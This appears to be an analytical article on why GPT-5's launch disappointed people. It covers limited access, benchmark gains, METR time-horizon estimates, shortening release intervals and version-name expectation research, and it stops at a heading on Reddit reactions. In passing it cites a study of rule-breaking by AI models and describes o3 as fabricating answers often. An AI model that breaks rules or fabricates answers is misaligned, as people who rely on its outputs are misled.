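| Feature of GPT-5 | Release that first brought it | Who had it before August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
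| GPT-4-level answers and image input without a subscription | GPT-4o, May 2024 | All ChatGPT users |
| Reasoning at length before answering | o1-preview, September 2024 | Subscribers at first |
| Searching, running code and examining images while reasoning | o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | Mainly subscribers |
| Automatic choice between a quick answer and longer reasoning | GPT-5, August 2025 | Nobody |

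TestingCatalog's *OpenAI’s o3 and o4‑mini bring smarter tools and faster reasoning to ChatGPT* (2025) reports that even free users could try o4-mini, a reasoning model, from April 2025 by choosing a "Think" mode. They had to know that the mode existed and when it would help, whereas GPT-5 selected reasoning automatically.

GPT-5 scored higher than o3, but o3 had already achieved most of the gain since GPT-4o. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, about six points above o3. o3 had scored about 36 points above GPT-4o. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that GPT-5 scored 94.6% on the 2025 AIME and o3 scored 88.9%.

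Most people had not been using o3. In *GPT-5*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford estimates that only 12 to 14 million of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users paid for it, so about 98% used the free version. GPT-5 was a larger change for these free users than for people who had used o3, though perhaps not as large as the launch scores imply, since Wildeford had the impression that free accounts did not get the extended reasoning.

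### Why specialist gains were hard to see

Limited access explains part of the problem, but people who could use the newest models often had no task that would show the difference. For example, a model may solve eight times as many AIME problems as its predecessor but write a similar birthday message.

Anthropic's addendum contains unusually direct evidence of this. The company asked people to chat with its models and say whether they preferred the answers to those of the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 50% meaning no preference. In programming, the raters preferred the June version to Claude 3 Opus 61% of the time, so they could see that improvement. They preferred the October version to the June version only 52% of the time, although the October update brought the larger gain on SWE-bench Verified.

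The mismatch is even sharper for the small Claude 3.5 Haiku. It solved more SWE-bench problems than the June Sonnet (40.6% against 33.4%), but raters chose its programming answers only 45% of the time. This is probably because SWE-bench requires a model to work through a large project on its own, while people in a chat tend to ask for short pieces of code that the June model could already write. The October model did better with raters on documents (61%) and creative writing (58%), which got much less attention in the launch announcement.

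Judging a difficult answer also takes expertise. GPQA Diamond consists of questions that specialists in other fields failed to answer even after more than 30 minutes with full internet access. Someone outside the field therefore has little chance of noticing that a model now gets 77% of such questions right instead of 50%. Shortly before o1 came out, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark remarked that models were approaching a technical depth most non-experts could not evaluate, according to Alliance for the Future's *Newscard*. A dozen people then asked the newsletter's writer to assess o1.

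People notice improvements they can inspect for themselves. OpenAI showed paid graders websites built by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and the graders preferred GPT-4.1's 80% of the time. They could judge the pages by looking at them, without reading the code.

Another interpretation is that users overlooked these gains because they had little use for them. Wildeford argues that models are already smart enough for many purposes, and that speed, cost and reliability hold businesses back more than intelligence does. By that standard, GPT-4o was a more important release than o1. Wildeford also warns that benchmarks favour well-defined tasks with easily checked answers. Reinforcement learning helps most with the same tasks, so scores can rise faster than general usefulness. OpenAI's reason for withdrawing GPT-4.5 fits this view. The company said GPT-4.1 offered similar or better performance on many key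 capabilities at much lower cost.

This argument is strongest for everyday chat and weaker for professional work, where the people who benefit may never use the model directly. Blue J, a company that makes tax research software, told OpenAI that GPT-4.1 was 53% more accurate than GPT-4o on its hardest tax scenarios. OpenAI chose which customers to quote, and Blue J ran the test itself, so the figure may overstate the improvement. But if it is roughly right, a taxpayer whose adviser used the software could have received better advice without knowing the model had changed.

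## How the time between releases sets the size of each step

Most of what OpenAI advertised in GPT-5 had already reached its subscribers in earlier releases. More frequent releases leave less time for improvement between models, so each new one can look less impressive even when the technology improves as fast as before.

Suppose that capability grows at a steady rate g and that a company releases a model every d months. Each model then improves on the previous one by

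step = g × d

A company that halves its release interval also halves the size of each step, but its total progress over several years stays the same.

METR's time horizon suits this calculation because it has grown roughly exponentially, so g can be measured in doublings per month. In the original data, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 (METR, 2026). At that rate, a company that releases a model every 28 months multiplies the horizon by 16 (four doublings) with each release. A company that releases one every month lengthens it by only about 10% each time, but after 28 months the two companies' models are equally capable.

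Suppose also that users notice an improvement only if it reaches some threshold, such as one doubling. Customers of the slower company then notice every release. Customers of the faster company notice none of the 28 if they always compare a model with last month's, although someone who stopped using the product for seven months would notice the difference on returning. The threshold is an assumption, and it presumably varies between people and tasks. Anthropic's raters barely preferred the October 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet for programming despite its large benchmark gain, which suggests that some threshold exists but doesn't show where it is.

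Nathan Lambert made the same argument in Interconnects when GPT-5 came out. He wrote that progress on evaluations had felt slower because releases were so frequent and each step was smaller, but that many small steps add up to a big change.

The formula treats g as a single number, but g differs between kinds of work. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Someone who uses AI mainly for such work may see small steps however long a company waits between releases.

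### From GPT-3 to GPT-5

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). To estimate it, METR pays skilled people to attempt a set of tasks, and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. A model then attempts each task several times. METR fits a curve to the results that gives the probability of success on a task of length t:

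p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the probability is 50%.

A model with a two-hour horizon cannot necessarily do everything a person can do in two hours. The test tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear goals that a program can check. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

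METR's 2025 estimates for the main GPT models were as follows:

| Model | Time horizon | Doublings since the previous model listed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 9 seconds | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 36 seconds | 2.0 |
| GPT-4 | 5 minutes | 3.1 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 4.8 |

The number of doublings between two models is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of their horizons. The horizon doubled about 5.1 times (log₂(300/9)) in the 34 months from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and about 4.8 times (log₂(137/5)) in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The jump to GPT-5 was therefore slightly smaller, but the doublings came slightly faster, every 6.1 months instead of every 6.7.

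Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* says the same estimates suggest "a relative slowdown", but notes that GPT-5 arrived after a shorter wait. Dividing the gains by time removes the apparent slowdown.

Epoch AI reports the two jumps as 36-fold and 25-fold increases, or 5.2 and 4.6 doublings. These figures differ slightly from the ones above because METR's estimate for GPT-4 was 5.4 minutes before rounding. In both sets of figures, GPT-5's jump is slightly smaller in total but slightly larger per month. Epoch considers both jumps consistent with the longer-term trend.

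Neither difference is large enough to rank the jumps with confidence. METR's confidence interval for GPT-5 ran from 68 to 281 minutes, a range of two doublings, while the jumps differ by only about a third of a doubling in the rounded figures. The 2025 data do support the claim that the jumps were similar in size and speed.

Early ChatGPT users saw much faster progress. They started with GPT-3.5 at the end of November 2022 and could use GPT-4 less than four months later, a gain of three doublings that would take about 21 months at the long-run rate. Obsolete points out that the technology behind the first ChatGPT was already nearly a year old at launch. Users therefore saw at least a year of progress in a few months, which could not continue once OpenAI released models soon after training them.

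### Dividing the gain between GPT-4 and GPT-5

The next table divides the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 among OpenAI's main releases, using both METR's 2025 estimates and its 2026 revisions. METR's data file lists GPT-5's original horizon as 138 minutes, but the figure usually given is 137.

| Model | Months since the previous model listed | Horizon, 2025 estimate | Doublings gained | Horizon, revised estimate | Doublings gained |
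|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | – | 5.4 min | – | 3.5 min | – |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 9 min | 0.8 | 6 min | 0.8 |
| o1 | 7 | 41 min | 2.2 | 38 min | 2.7 |
| o3 | 4 | 94 min | 1.2 | 121 min | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 138 min | 0.6 | 214 min | 0.8 |

In both sets of estimates, o1 accounts for a little under half of the gain and GPT-5 for only about an eighth to a seventh. A subscriber who switched from o3 to GPT-5 got a horizon 47% longer by the 2025 estimates, or 77% longer by the revised ones. Someone who went straight from GPT-4o to GPT-5's reasoning model got one at least 15 times as long. If users notice an improvement only when the horizon at least doubles, the switch from GPT-4o would have been very noticeable, while the switch from o3 would have gone unnoticed.

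The size of each step does not match the interval before it as closely as the formula suggests. GPT-4o came after the longest wait but added less than one doubling, while o1 added more than two after half the wait. OpenAI designed GPT-4o largely for speed, price and audio, and o1 to reason through difficult problems. The release schedule divided 29 months of progress into several steps, but the size of each step also depended on what OpenAI was trying to improve.

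People who followed several companies saw even smaller steps. In METR's 2025 estimates, the longest horizon rose from 9 minutes with GPT-4o to 19 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 22 with o1-preview, 30 with the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41 with o1, 56 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 94 with o3, 109 with Grok 4 (from Elon Musk's company xAI) and 138 with GPT-5. The horizon grew 15-fold in eight steps over 15 months, and only the first step at least doubled it. The steps were smaller for these people because the time between advances by any company was much shorter than the time between OpenAI's releases.

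### How METR's revisions change the comparison

In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours. GPT-4's estimated horizon fell by 35%, to 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5's rose by 55%, to 3 hours 34 minutes. These changes raised the estimated gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 to 61-fold, or 5.9 doublings, an average of one every 4.9 months.

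METR did not re-estimate GPT-3 because that would have required significant changes to the software that lets models use tools. Combining GPT-3's old estimate with GPT-4's new one gives 4.5 doublings between the two models, or one every 7.5 months. By this measure, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was both larger and faster than the one before it, but the comparison is less reliable because it mixes two sets of tasks.

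METR made another correction in March 2026, after finding a mistake in how it fitted the curves. It reported that the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less. Even if GPT-5's horizon fell by the full 20%, it would still be 5.6 doublings above GPT-4's January estimate. The choice of tasks matters more, and often makes estimates uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. In another 2026 METR post, one of the original paper's main authors warns that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

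A more serious problem is that one doubling may not represent the same amount of progress as another. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They used which models solved each task to estimate its difficulty for AI, then compared that difficulty with the time people needed. Difficulty rose steadily with human time over most of the range but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A model that can do 3-minute tasks is therefore already close to doing 30-minute tasks, but the next tenfold increase, to 5 hours, is much harder.

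GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1-preview all fall within this flat range. Ignoring any gain between 2 and 30 minutes gives a rough sense of how much this matters. The jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is then 3.7 doublings, compared with 2.8 from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on the revised estimates. The jump to GPT-4 is again the larger one, and slightly the faster. This calculation is extreme, since difficulty does rise a little in that range, but it shows that the ranking of the two jumps depends on the method.

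It also changes how much credit each release gets. Most of o1's gain disappears, o3 accounts for more than half of what remains, and GPT-5's share roughly doubles, to between a quarter and 30%. GPT-5 contributes less than o3 under either method. At least for software tasks, o1's large share of the doublings may partly reflect how METR's scale works, but its gains in competition mathematics are separate evidence that it was a substantial advance.

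Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, quotes the policy writer Dean Ball's view that frontier models improved more in the single year from April 2024, with GPT-4 Turbo, to April 2025, with o3, than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. METR's 2025 estimates do not support this for total gain, since the time horizon rose by about 3.7 doublings during that year and 5.1 from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The revised estimates do support it, with about 5.3 doublings during the year and 4.5 from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

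Ball was describing performance and usefulness in general, so software tasks only partly test the claim. Much of the measured gain also falls in the flat range. But on either set of estimates, the horizon grew at least twice as fast per month as it had between GPT-3 and GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-4o, o1-preview, o1, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1 in between, so few users would have experienced that year as a single jump.

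Frequent releases can also produce steps too small for METR to detect. Its time-horizon estimates were 6 hours 34 minutes for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, 6 hours 30 minutes for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and 5 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.4 in March. Each estimate is uncertain by about a factor of two, so three months was too short a period to judge the trend. Someone who read only these three estimates might have concluded that OpenAI had stopped making progress, but METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in June was 11 hours 18 minutes.

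### How often companies release models

The measured rate of model releases depends heavily on which models a researcher counts. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of rule-breaking by AI models, includes 44 versions released between March 2025 and October 2026, or about two a month. It samples six model families and leaves out versions no longer available.

Finance researchers need a stricter definition to test whether a particular release moved share prices. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) identifies 29 frontier events, plus 36 flagship or series-defining releases by companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. Models in the second group that share an event day count as one event.

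These totals do not show whether the intervals between releases have shortened, so the table uses *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026), which counts 67 flagship text and reasoning models that seven developers released between March 2023 and July 2026. It is one person's list rather than an academic dataset, but Segreto applies a single rule throughout and counts models launched together as one release. The table gives the average number of days between releases.

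| Year | All seven developers | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 38 | – | – |
| 2024 | 29 | 103 | 116 |
| 2025 | 14 | 52 | 55 |
| 2026, to mid-July | 8 | 35 | 29 |

AI companies together put out a new release every eight days, and Segreto attributes much of the increase in pace to the entry of more companies. But OpenAI's own interval between releases also fell by about two-thirds between 2024 and 2026, and Anthropic's fell by three-quarters, though Google's widened in 2026.

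OpenAI has also shortened the time between releases. It took 29 months to release the eight main models that followed GPT-4, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5, and 13 months to release the next eight, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-6 Astra. The average interval fell from 110 days to 49, and the time between whole-number versions also fell by more than half. At a constant rate of progress, the step from GPT-5 to GPT-6 would be less than half the size of the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

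Progress has also sped up. METR's January 2026 revision put the time horizon's doubling time at 196 days since 2019, but 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. At the 196-day rate, the horizon would grow by 44% over OpenAI's average interval between releases in 2024, but by only 13% over its average interval in 2026. If the horizon instead doubled every 89 days, the 2026 figure would be 31%. Faster progress can offset much of the effect of shorter intervals, but the rate of progress would have had to triple to offset all of it.

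Even a careful count requires deciding what qualifies as a release. Wu and colleagues distinguish new releases from dated updates to an existing model and from replacements of the model behind an existing service. DeepSeek's V4-Pro-0813, for example, is a dated update that a researcher could reasonably include or exclude. Counting GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 separately adds a two-day interval to OpenAI's record, although the two models served different purposes. Counting every small model and update will produce very short intervals, many of which have little to do with the best available performance.

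Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations of training compute by the end of 2028. Their median forecast for models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date stays at 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028. These forecasts show how product launches could become much more frequent while the number of models near the largest training run hardly changes.

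### Why the intervals shortened

Competition gave companies a reason to release models sooner. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, it had no serious rival, so it could wait to release a much more capable model that, according to Obsolete, it already had. After GPT-4, competitors began releasing models almost as soon as they had trained them, and by 2025 rivals were beating the best existing models nearly every month. A company that held back a finished model for a year would have spent much of that year selling a weaker product than its competitors.

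Segreto argues that business customers make this pressure especially strong, because a developer that slows down can lose API revenue to a rival within a quarter. Investors may add to the pressure. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) describe a cycle in which high benchmark scores attract users and capital, which makes further high scores more valuable. They simulated this market and did not measure companies' decisions, so the cycle is a plausible cause of shorter release intervals, but their work does not prove it.

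Repeatable post-training let companies respond to competition with more frequent releases, because they no longer had to save their improvements for the next large pre-training run. OpenAI also had a policy reason to release models often, since it had long argued that gradual releases would help society adapt.

These causes are difficult to separate because they reinforced each other. Competition made small improvements worth selling, and post-training let companies produce them regularly. Companies also released each model size separately, which increased the number of launches.

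Segreto expects companies to find it harder to keep shortening the time between releases. Part of the decrease so far came from switching from occasional flagships to point releases, which they can do only once. To keep halving the intervals, they would need something new, such as faster training runs or AI that automates more of the research.

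## How a version number creates an expectation

Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many people had a firm idea of how good a model with that name should be, although hardly anyone outside the company had used it.

### Where the expectations of GPT-5 came from

Much of the expectation came from earlier releases. Understanding AI argued that disappointment was inevitable because previous whole-number versions had brought such large advances. GPT-2 was the first language model that could write coherent paragraphs on a wide range of topics. GPT-3 could do many tasks from a written instruction, without retraining. GPT-4 was so much better than its rivals that they needed a year to catch up. The pattern covered only three models, but it had no exceptions. People also had a reason to expect it to continue, because it seemed to be explained by the rule of thumb that each whole number meant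 about 100 times as much training compute.

Sam Altman encouraged people to expect a large jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5. In March 2024, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, he said that GPT-4 "kind of sucks" compared with what OpenAI needed to build, and that he expected "the delta between 5 and 4" to be the same as the one between 4 and 3. METR's 2025 time-horizon estimates suggest that he was roughly right, since the two jumps were similar in size. If people were disappointed anyway, they were probably hoping for a noticeable leap on launch day, which the large gain since 2023 did not give them.

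Altman was already uneasy about leaps. OpenAI released models gradually, a policy it calls iterative deployment, which was meant to prevent surprises. When Fridman said that progress still seemed to come in jumps, Altman replied that OpenAI was "somehow missing the mark" and might release GPT-5 "in a different way". Fridman suggested versions 4.71 and 4.72, but added that people like to celebrate milestones. Altman agreed and said OpenAI liked them too. He also promised "an amazing new model this year" and said he didn't know what OpenAI would call it. The interview contained both a forecast of a leap and a wish to avoid one, but the forecast was much easier to remember.

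The wait for GPT-5 raised expectations further. In *Slaughterhouse GPT-5*, published by the news outlet Puck on launch day, Krietzberg recalls that many people had expected GPT-5 in 2024, about a year after GPT-4. GPT-5 came sooner after GPT-4 than GPT-4 had after GPT-3, but the wait probably felt long to early ChatGPT users, who had got GPT-4 within months. Each time OpenAI released a model under another name, it also seemed to be saving "GPT-5" for something better. Krietzberg writes that none of these models was "apparently worthy of the lofty GPT-5 title".

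OpenAI gave some warning in February, when Altman announced that GPT-5 would combine the company's existing kinds of model. Understanding AI interprets this as a decision to use the name for "a reboot of ChatGPT as a product", because OpenAI had no model that could meet the expectations for GPT-5. Anyone who followed the announcement closely had little reason to expect a much larger model.

The launch publicity instead encouraged high expectations. Shortly before the event, Altman posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying space station in *Star Wars*. During the livestream he promised "PhD-level intelligence for everyone!", a standard that GPT-5 could easily fail to meet in an ordinary conversation. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes a viewer who had paid little attention to OpenAI until the Death Star post, then saw mistakes in the presentation's charts and concluded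 that the company had "lost the plot".

Commentators disagree about how much the publicity mattered. Understanding AI says that OpenAI did nothing in particular to hype the new version. The Algorithmic Bridge, another newsletter, wrote just before the launch that GPT-5 faced "impossible expectations", which it blamed on constant exaggeration by OpenAI and the wider AI community. The second view fits the record better if the 2024 interview counts as publicity. But the name and the publicity are hard to separate, because in that interview Altman was telling people what the number 5 would mean.

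### How expectations affect satisfaction

Consumer researchers have studied this kind of disappointment for decades under the name expectation–disconfirmation theory. Richard Oliver set out the main model in *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions* (1980). In it, a customer's satisfaction depends on what they expected and on disconfirmation, the gap between expected and perceived performance. The gap is positive if the product seems better than expected and negative if it seems worse. Oliver's two-stage field study of flu vaccination, which included both vaccinated and unvaccinated people, supported the model.

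A simple version of the model is

satisfaction = a × E + b × (P − E)

where E is expected performance, P is perceived performance, and a and b are positive weights. The first term represents assimilation, the tendency of people who expect a good product to see one. The second represents contrast, their tendency to notice a shortfall. Collecting the terms gives

satisfaction = b × P + (a − b) × E

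A higher expectation therefore lowers satisfaction only if contrast (b) is stronger than assimilation (a). If assimilation is stronger, an ambitious name makes people happier with the same product. The theory alone doesn't predict whether calling a model GPT-5 will backfire, because that depends on which effect is stronger for that product.

*Models of Consumer Satisfaction Formation* describes a later laboratory experiment in which perceived performance affected satisfaction directly, as well as through the gap between performance and expectations, so a very good product can please even people who expected more. The gap also doesn't explain low expectations well, because someone who expects a bad product and gets one is unlikely to be satisfied even though the product matched their expectations. TheorizeIt's *Expectation confirmation theory* notes that researchers have therefore proposed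 other standards of comparison, such as a customer's desires, ideals or experience with past products. A ChatGPT subscriber might have judged GPT-5 against what its name led them to expect, against o3, or against a wish for a model that never makes things up, and only the first of these standards depends directly on the name.

### Experiments on numbers and labels

Most experiments on product names concern cameras, printers and other ordinary goods, so they can only suggest how people respond to the names of AI models.

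Gunasti and Ross (2010), in *How and When Alphanumeric Brand Names Affect Consumer Preferences*, tested whether people treat a higher number as a sign of a better product. They asked 51 students to choose between two cameras of the same brand, each better than the other in one respect. They then swapped the numbers in the names. The share of students who chose the same camera was 64% when it had the higher number and 31% when it had the lower one. For a photocopier, the figures were 55% and 23%.

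In another experiment, 74 students looked at sample pages from two printers and chose which one they wanted a chance to win. Without model names, 23% chose the printer whose pages were visibly worse. When the researchers called it the HP 530 and the better one the HP 210, the share rose to 53%. A third group first saw printers from Dell and Epson whose higher-numbered models printed better pages, and 78% of them then chose the worse HP printer. The increase from 53% to 78% was only marginally significant, but it resembles what happened with GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4, where people saw a consistent series and then relied on the next number.

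Gunasti and Ross also asked 198 students to write down their thoughts while choosing. Students who disliked effortful thinking tended to apply a simple rule that higher is better, and they thought of the name early. Students who enjoyed effortful thinking were more likely to use the number to work out missing facts, for example that a copier called CR-P30 prints 30 pages a minute. AI enthusiasts did something similar when they inferred GPT-5's training compute from its name, one of the few clues they had. The effect extended to an unfamiliar hologram device whose specifications meant nothing to the students, but not to jeans.

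These students chose products without using them for any length of time, so the experiments are evidence about expectations, not later disappointment. The printer result counts against the idea that a high number backfires, because many students preferred the printer with the higher number even though they could see its worse pages. That is closer to assimilation than to contrast.

*Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) is closer to the case of GPT-5 because it measured people's opinions of a chatbot before and after they used it. Participants planned a trip with what they thought was an AI system, but a trained customer-support worker typed the answers, using a fixed database of hotels and flights. The researchers told some participants that the bot was modelled on a toddler or an inexperienced teenager, and others that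 it was modelled on a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional. The workers did not know which description each participant had read, and the language of the conversations did not differ significantly between the groups.

The main analysis covered 140 people. The last row of the table comes from a separate group of 80, who read a description but did not use the chatbot. All ratings use a five-point scale.

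| Rating | Low-competence label | High-competence label |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usability, before use | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability, after use | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Intention to keep using it, after use | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Interest in trying it, from the description alone | 1.50 | 2.95 |

In this experiment, impressive labels raised expectations and lowered later ratings of the same service, so contrast was stronger than assimilation. The labels also made people about twice as interested in trying the service. A company may therefore have to choose between a name that attracts attention on launch day and one that helps keep customers loyal a month later.

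In a follow-up, Khadpe and colleagues recruited about 20 people for each of several chatbot labels. Intention to keep using the chatbot averaged 4.42 for "toddler", 3.55 for "young student", 3.45 for "recent graduate" and 3.35 for "trained professional". Only the toddler label differed from the others by a statistically significant amount. Ratings varied so much between people that reliably detecting a 0.2-point difference would take several hundred participants per group. Calling a model GPT-4.6 instead of GPT-5 is surely more like changing "professional" to "graduate" than like changing it to "toddler". So although the experiment is good evidence that a label can matter, it does little to show that a slightly smaller number would have helped OpenAI.

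Bertini, Gourville and Ofek (2011), in *The best way to name your product 2.0*, compared names that continue a series with names that break from it. According to CBS News' *Choosing the Right Name for a Follow-On Product*, they found that a continued name leads shoppers to expect improvements to existing features. A new name, such as GameCube for the successor to the Nintendo 64, leads them to expect fundamentally new features and makes the purchase seem riskier but potentially more rewarding.

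By that rule, "o1" was a good name for a model that worked in a new way, and "GPT-5" should have suggested a better GPT-4. Many people expected far more, most likely because earlier GPT versions had brought leaps, and that history outweighed the usual meaning of a continued name.

### Whether the name caused the disappointment

Several observers blamed the name. Mowshowitz attributed the disappointment to high expectations and hype, "largely due to it being called GPT-5 and what that implied". John Licato, an AI researcher at the University of South Florida, called the model "GPT-4.2" and told Krietzberg that it would be better than its predecessors but would disappoint people "given that it's the big version number".

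A commentator who posts as Teortaxes, quoted by Mowshowitz, is an even clearer example. Teortaxes considered GPT-5's reasoning model the best available for most tasks, but was "mainly upset at the disgusting decision" to name it GPT-5. The product's quality alone does not easily explain this reaction.

However, people are not always good judges of why they feel let down. These critics might have complained less if the version number had been lower, but they also wanted things that a different name could not have given them. Licato had hoped for much better video processing and saw "absolutely nothing groundbreaking". Teortaxes had wanted news of something like a new candidate for a cancer drug.

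A proper test would give many people the same model and tell them, at random, that it was GPT-4.6, GPT-5 or a new model with no version number. It would also vary whether they saw the launch publicity. If the name mattered, the GPT-5 group would expect more and then rate the model lower, even with identical publicity. If the publicity mattered, people who saw it would give lower ratings, whatever name they had been given. If the product was the problem, all the groups would be about equally unimpressed. Nobody appears to have run this experiment with GPT-5, and it would be difficult now because many participants would already know the model's reputation.

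Weaker evidence comes from the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, which predicted "unfair disappointment" before GPT-5 launched. Neither the product's performance nor the faults of its first days could have influenced that judgement, so it supports an explanation based on expectations. But the newsletter also gave a reason unrelated to expectations, predicting that GPT-5 would improve mainly on problems too hard for most people to check, while familiar errors would remain.

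GPT-4.5 is a useful comparison because OpenAI gave it a modest number and a subdued launch. Altman called it a "giant, expensive model" that "won't crush benchmarks". Many people still regarded it as a failure, so a model can disappoint even without a new whole number in its name. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4.5 was very expensive and press reports had already suggested that OpenAI once meant it to be GPT-5.

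The effect of publicity is particularly hard to separate from the quality of the product. Mowshowitz observes that Altman tends to play down releases that are impressive relative to expectations and promote the unimpressive ones. If he is right, the most heavily promoted models would disappoint people more often even if promotion changed no one's opinion. The critic Gary Marcus, quoted in Understanding AI, called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming", a phrase that combines the possible causes.

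The disappointment was also arguably partly reasonable. Mowshowitz appeals to conservation of expected evidence. If an astonishing GPT-5 would have been evidence of very fast progress, an ordinary one must be at least slight evidence against it. OpenAI's decision to use the name for a refinement is also evidence against it, since the company presumably would have preferred to use it for something better. On this view, the number biased people's judgement, but they also learned from it what OpenAI considered its best candidate after 29 months, and some had hoped for more.

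The name GPT-5 very probably raised expectations, given the history of the series, Altman's forecast and the experiments on numbered products. It is less certain that the name made people like the model less than they would have liked the same model with the same publicity and a smaller number. The statements by Licato and Teortaxes suggest that it did for some close followers of AI, but are little evidence of how the name affected the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT without following its version numbers.

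### Giving the name to an earlier model

OpenAI could have avoided the problem by using the name GPT-5 sooner. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon wrote after the launch that o3 was so far ahead of GPT-4 that it "alone could have been called GPT-5". Understanding AI would have given the name to the earlier o1.

METR's time-horizon estimates give a rough idea of how large each of these steps would have been. The last column uses METR's 2025 estimates, followed by its January 2026 revision.

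| Model with the name GPT-5 | Months after GPT-4 | Doublings of the time horizon since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 21 | 2.9 / 3.4 |
| o3 | 25 | 4.1 / 5.1 |
| The actual GPT-5 | 29 | 4.7 / 5.9 |

If OpenAI had released o3 as GPT-5, the new whole number would have marked most of the gain since GPT-4, and it would have arrived four months earlier. The August model could then have been called GPT-5.1, and few people would have found its gain of less than one doubling strange for a decimal update. A commentator in Mowshowitz's collection makes a similar point, describing GPT-5 as a product that had already been in public testing for six months.

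But o3 might have disappointed people in other ways if it had been called GPT-5. Mowshowitz nicknamed it "the Lying Liar" because it made things up so often, and he considers the reduction in such errors the most important improvement in the real GPT-5. Only subscribers had o3, so almost all ChatGPT users would have read about GPT-5 without being able to try it. The first version of o1 was slow, and even subscribers could use it only sparingly. People who expected GPT-5 to improve everything at once could have been at least as unhappy with either model as they were with the real GPT-5.

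The counterfactual is most convincing for people who followed AI closely and had access to the reasoning models, because they would have seen the large gain and the new version number together. For a free user who went straight from GPT-4o to the new default model, an earlier GPT-5 available only to subscribers would have changed little except the name of the later upgrade.

### Anticipation in 2026

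By 2026 companies were also attracting attention with names such as Astra, Fable and Mythos. Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* (2026) describes how rumours about these models spread that August. A typical rumour starts with an account called "leo", which has more than 34,000 followers on X. A larger account, "Chubby", repeats it to more than 130,000, and then investors, writers and company founders add their own theories.

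After an OpenAI employee posted about the company's coding product, some people used numerology to guess the release date of OpenAI's Astra model. OpenAI had reportedly not chosen a version number for Astra at the start of that month, so people were excited about the model before they knew whether it would be GPT-6.

Even a small version change can excite people. When users suspected that Anthropic was testing Fable 5.1, AI news accounts eagerly spread the story. One person remarked that Anthropic tends to release updates "unceremoniously", which suggests that a company's habits also shape what people expect. Some people also came up with version numbers themselves. Two months after Anthropic released Mythos 5, Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, speculated that the company had already trained "Mythos 2" and was using it to train "Mythos 3".

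This evidence comes from unusually devoted followers of AI, and it measures their attention, not how large an improvement they expected. Research on other products is mixed. PsyPost reports an experiment in which 306 people rated how good a brand of crisps would taste. The average was 5.42 out of 7 when the brand name contained a number written as a word and 4.85 when it contained no number. Names with digits scored in between. In the chatbot study, however, participants who received no label expected almost as much as those who read a high-competence one, with average ratings of 2.99 and 3.10.

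A name without a number probably removes the expectation that the next step will match the last one in the series. The name "GPT-5" encouraged people to compare the step from 4 to 5 with the step from 3 to 4, while "Astra" on its own gave them no earlier step to compare. OpenAI gave up that advantage when it launched the model as GPT-6 Astra. Still, it settled on the number so late that people had at most a few weeks to associate it with that model, compared with more than two years of speculation about GPT-5.

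## How users reacted when new models arrived

People's expectations of GPT-5 are easier to document than their reactions after trying it. The largest study of such reactions, *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026), compares what people wrote before and after 35 model releases. It uses 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums about AI, dating from October 2022 to December 2025.

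### Reactions on Reddit

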